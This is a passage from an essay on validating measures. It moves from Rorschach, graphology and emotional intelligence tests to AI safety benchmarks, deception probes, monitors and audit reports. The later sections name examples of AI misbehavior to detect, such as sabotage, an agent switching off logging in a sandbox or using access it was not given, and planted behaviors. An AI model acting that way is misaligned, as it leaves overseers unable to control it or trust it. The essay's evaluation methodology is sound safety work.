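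Comparing the Rorschach test with chance helped keep it in use, because a score that correlates with a diagnosis looks valid until someone compares it with a cheaper test. Clinical experience probably also helped. Wood, Nezworski and colleagues (2001), in *The Misperception of Psychopathology*, report that defenders answered early critics by saying experience had confirmed the test's value. But some evidence suggests that the Comprehensive System, a method of scoring the test, wrongly indicated depression or a personality disorder in about 75% of normal people. Clinicians who see only patients would rarely notice these false alarms, because nearly all their patients have a problem.

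Sellers also have little reason to look for such errors. If customers already trust a test, checking it may drive some away, and even a good result brings in few new ones. Critics complained that they often couldn't examine the unpublished reliability and validity studies from Rorschach Workshops, the organization run by the system's creator, John Exner.

### Graphology in hiring

Graphologists infer personality from handwriting, and some employers have used them to choose staff. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon endorsed graphology in 1933, and its defenders argue that handwriting, unlike a birth date, is a sample of a person's behavior.

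*The predictive validity of graphological inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) combined 17 studies in which 63 graphologists and 51 other people evaluated 1,223 handwriting samples. When applicants had written about themselves, the graphologists' judgments had correlations of about 0.15 to 0.18 with a general measure of success at work. Psychologists who knew nothing about graphology did better. In the few studies where the text was neutral, the graphologists' validity was close to zero.

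When graphologists predicted job performance better than chance, they were probably relying on the content of what applicants wrote rather than the handwriting. In *Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?* (1986), Ben-Shakhar and colleagues tested this with autobiographies by bank employees. They extracted facts such as education from each text and combined them in a linear formula, which predicted supervisors' ratings better than either the graphologists or a clinical psychologist did. The graphologists' judgments still correlated roughly 0.2 to 0.3 with those ratings, so graphology would have looked useful if it had been compared only with chance.

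A larger review by Dean in 1992 estimated a correlation of 0.12 between graphologists' inferences and personality, even when the text was neutral. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, note that flawed studies may have inflated this figure. Handwriting also gives clues to the writer's gender and social background, but an employer can learn these more easily in other ways. There is therefore no good evidence that graphology adds anything to hiring decisions.

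King and Koehler's experiments help explain why people believe in graphology anyway. They showed people with no knowledge of graphology 40 handwriting samples, each paired at random with an invented personality profile. The participants saw the relationships that graphologists claim, such as large handwriting going with egotism, although the data contained almost no such relationships. They saw them because the words used for the handwriting and the traits seem related, as "large" and "egotistical" do. This gave graphology face validity, the appearance of measuring the right thing, which led participants to see evidence that wasn't there.

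Vague reports can also make a measure seem accurate. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them the same description, presented as if it were individual. He had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. An assessment specialist told Personnel Today that graphology reports often seem accurate because they list flattering qualities, sometimes so vaguely that they could fit anyone.

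People can make this mistake even when the test is valid. Wood and colleagues' 2002 review cites a 1955 study by Sundberg in which people generally couldn't tell a real interpretation of their own MMPI results from a fake one. A customer's satisfaction with a report is therefore weak evidence even for a good test.

Employers also never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do well, and a graphologist with no skill picks 50 of the 100. About 35 of those 50 will succeed, and about 35 of the 50 rejected applicants would have succeeded too. The employer sees only the 70% success rate among the people hired and credits the graphologist.

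Finally, a method can seem trustworthy because it is said to be widely used. News reports and scientific articles repeated that about 85% of European companies used graphology, but one frequently cited source for that number gave no data. For *How Widespread is Graphology in Personnel Selection Practice?* (2009), Bangerter, König and colleagues searched Swiss job advertisements from 1950 to 2007. On average, only 2.7% of vacancies asked for a handwritten letter, and from 2000 onward fewer than 1% did. Some employers may have asked for handwriting later in the process, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that the myth of widespread use makes people more tolerant of graphology, which is plausible but harder to prove.

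### Emotional intelligence tests

Emotional intelligence is, roughly, skill at recognizing and managing emotions. Two kinds of tests measure it, and they have fared differently: ability tests, which have better and worse answers, and questionnaires that ask people to describe themselves.

Ability tests of emotional intelligence add very little on average. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* reports two meta-analyses in which these tests explained an extra 0.2% and 0.4% of the variation in job performance after general intelligence and personality. The gain was 1.5% in jobs that require emotional labor, such as staying friendly with difficult customers. One of the two analyses, Joseph and Newman's *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), found that people with high scores tended to perform better in such jobs but worse in jobs that require little emotional labor. These opposite effects partly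 cancel out in an average across all jobs.

The difference might matter in the earlier hiring example. Suppose intelligence and personality already explain 25% of the variation in performance, and an emotional intelligence test costs $3 per applicant, or $1,800 for 600 applicants. With the same figures for the value of good secretaries, explaining another 0.4% of the variation would be worth about $1,100 in the first year, and another 1.5% would be worth about $4,000. An employer might reasonably use the test only when hiring for a complaints desk.

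Self-report tests looked much better at first. They had a correlation of 0.47 with job performance and seemed to improve predictions beyond both intelligence and personality. But Joseph, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?*, found that these tests overlapped heavily with traits psychologists already measured, including personality, general mental ability, confidence in one's own abilities and self-rated performance. According to a second article in Emotion Researcher, the tests no longer predicted performance once researchers controlled for all of these.

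The self-report tests were a mixture of old measures under a new name. Their earlier gains over the baseline were real, but the baseline had left out most of those measures. An employer who uses none of the old measures might still find a self-report test convenient, even though it measures nothing new.

Defenders can point to *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2010), which found that self-report tests substantially improved predictions based on intelligence and the five main personality traits. Its lead author, Ernest O'Boyle, later joined the 2015 reassessment. *Emotional intelligence and job performance* (2021) combined 99 studies with 17,889 people and reported a validity of 0.45. That supports the claim that emotional intelligence tests predict performance, which critics had not denied, but doesn't answer the objection that other measures predict it equally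 well.

### Which of these problems affect AI safety

AI safety researchers also seldom check their measures against real outcomes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the 2026 review of 210 benchmarks, found few attempts to calibrate scores against anything outside the benchmark. One exception, MEDFAIR, linked its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. The review also cites 2025 work by Bean and colleagues on benchmarks that fail to connect their scores to what they claim to measure.

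Comparing a new measure only with chance, instead of with simpler methods, is probably the most common of the old mistakes. Even sparse autoencoders, a major research program, were not tested against simple probes on a large scale until 2025. Researchers also often give new names to old constructs. For example, some safety scores largely track capability.

Face validity can mislead whenever a signal has an appealing label. A "deception" probe might respond to fictional dialogue or nervous wording, and a reader who knows the label could still find its alarms convincing. The Rorschach's color score was supposed to measure emotional influence, and it did predict some diagnoses. But patients with borderline personality disorder, who have severe trouble regulating emotions, scored close to the average for healthy people, and Wood and colleagues concluded that the score probably doesn't measure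 emotional influence. To check a probe, researchers could repeat King and Koehler's experiment by showing reviewers alarms from the wrong transcripts and asking how well they fit.

Descriptions that fit everyone are less of a problem for numerical scores, which can be clearly wrong, but they could be a problem for written audit reports. For example, "the model sometimes agrees too readily with users" is true of many models. A lab can test its reports with Sundberg's method by giving developers one report about their model and one about another, then seeing whether they can pick the right one. AuditBench avoids much of the problem by requiring auditors to identify a specific planted behavior.

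Labs can study rejected cases more easily than employers can, because they can run a model they decided not to release in a simulated deployment. A lab that never examines its rejected cases has therefore partly chosen not to.

Developers have more incentive to test some measures than others. They often build their own tests, run them and decide what to publish, much as test sellers do. The 2026 review adds that easily understood scores can satisfy scholars, businesses and the media without measuring what matters most to the people affected. But a lab also pays to run its own monitors and has to deal with the harm they miss. If Hunsley and Meyer are right about why personnel psychology did better, labs should test incremental validity most carefully where they have the most to lose and the outcome is clear. The research so far fits this loosely. Anthropic measured what its probe added to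 a production classifier and how much computation it saved, while few public benchmarks have had any comparable test. Labs also sometimes publish unfavorable results, as OpenAI did when it reported that its deployment simulation didn't predict significantly better than the last release's rate.

### Using a signal before the evidence is in

A serious argument for using some unvalidated signals is that the outcomes they are meant to predict may be too rare to test them against. If one model release in 500 led to a catastrophe and developers made 50 releases a year, collecting even ten cases would take about a century, which is too long to wait. A lab that used only validated signals would have no way to look for the outcomes it most wants to prevent.

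Another defense of exploratory tools is that they can find problems nobody thought to test for. Of the 210 benchmarks in the 2026 review, 170 tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance, 33 searched for new forms of risks people already anticipated, and two looked for wholly unforeseen behavior. One of the two, by Perez and colleagues, used language models to write the tests and found some behaviors that got worse as models grew larger. Such a tool should be judged by how many confirmed problems it finds that the same effort with existing methods would miss. If a week with the tool uncovers three new problems and another week of ordinary testing uncovers one, the tool has added something even though nobody has calculated a correlation.

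The Suicide Constellation shows what can go wrong when provisional use has no deadline. Suicide is rare and terrible, so a promising predictor deserved attention. In 1977, Exner and Wylie reported a correlation of 0.54 with completed suicides, but they had chosen the score's components using the same sample, which almost certainly inflated the result. A 1993 study of 90 patients found no correlation with attempts. A careful study of 104 patients found a correlation of 0.51 with near-lethal attempts, but it appeared only in 2001, 24 years after the original. Without the 1977 study, the average correlation falls from 0.44 to about 0.29, and the two remaining studies disagree. Wood and colleagues want more research on the score and consider its use in clinical or legal decisions premature.

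A lab can limit the damage by using an unvalidated signal only to add scrutiny. If the signal is worthless and flags 200 transcripts at random, reading them at $10 each wastes $2,000. If the lab instead uses the signal to skip the half of its transcripts with the lowest scores, it will miss about half of the misbehavior that reviewing them all would have found. Extra scrutiny can still do harm by distracting auditors, as the Petri summaries distracted the agent in AuditBench, so auditors should record their own conclusions before they see the new signal.

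A lab can then gather the evidence in stages. The deadlines below are judgment calls, but models and monitors change so fast that if the lab waited much longer, it would be validating a signal for systems it no longer uses.

| Deadline | What the signal should have by then |
|---|---|
| Before first use | A false alarm rate on ordinary models, a comparison with the cheapest baseline on several model organisms, and a written statement of what result would end its use |
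| After three months | A record of what each alarm led to, reviews of a random sample of unflagged cases, and a count of confirmed problems that existing tools missed |
| By the next major release, or within a year | A forecast, fixed in advance, of a milder and more common outcome, scored against the baseline |
| After two major releases, or within two years | A gain over the baseline that holds up on new models or behaviors |

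For a signal meant to predict sabotage, a milder outcome to test it on might be an agent switching off logging in a sandbox or using access it wasn't given. Predicting these wouldn't prove that the signal predicts a catastrophe, because minor and major failures may have different causes, but it would be much better evidence than a convincing name. A signal that misses the last deadline should return to research and stop influencing decisions. An exploratory tool can stay in use as long as it keeps finding confirmed problems that the other tools miss, but a lab shouldn't treat a lack of findings from it as evidence that a model is safe.
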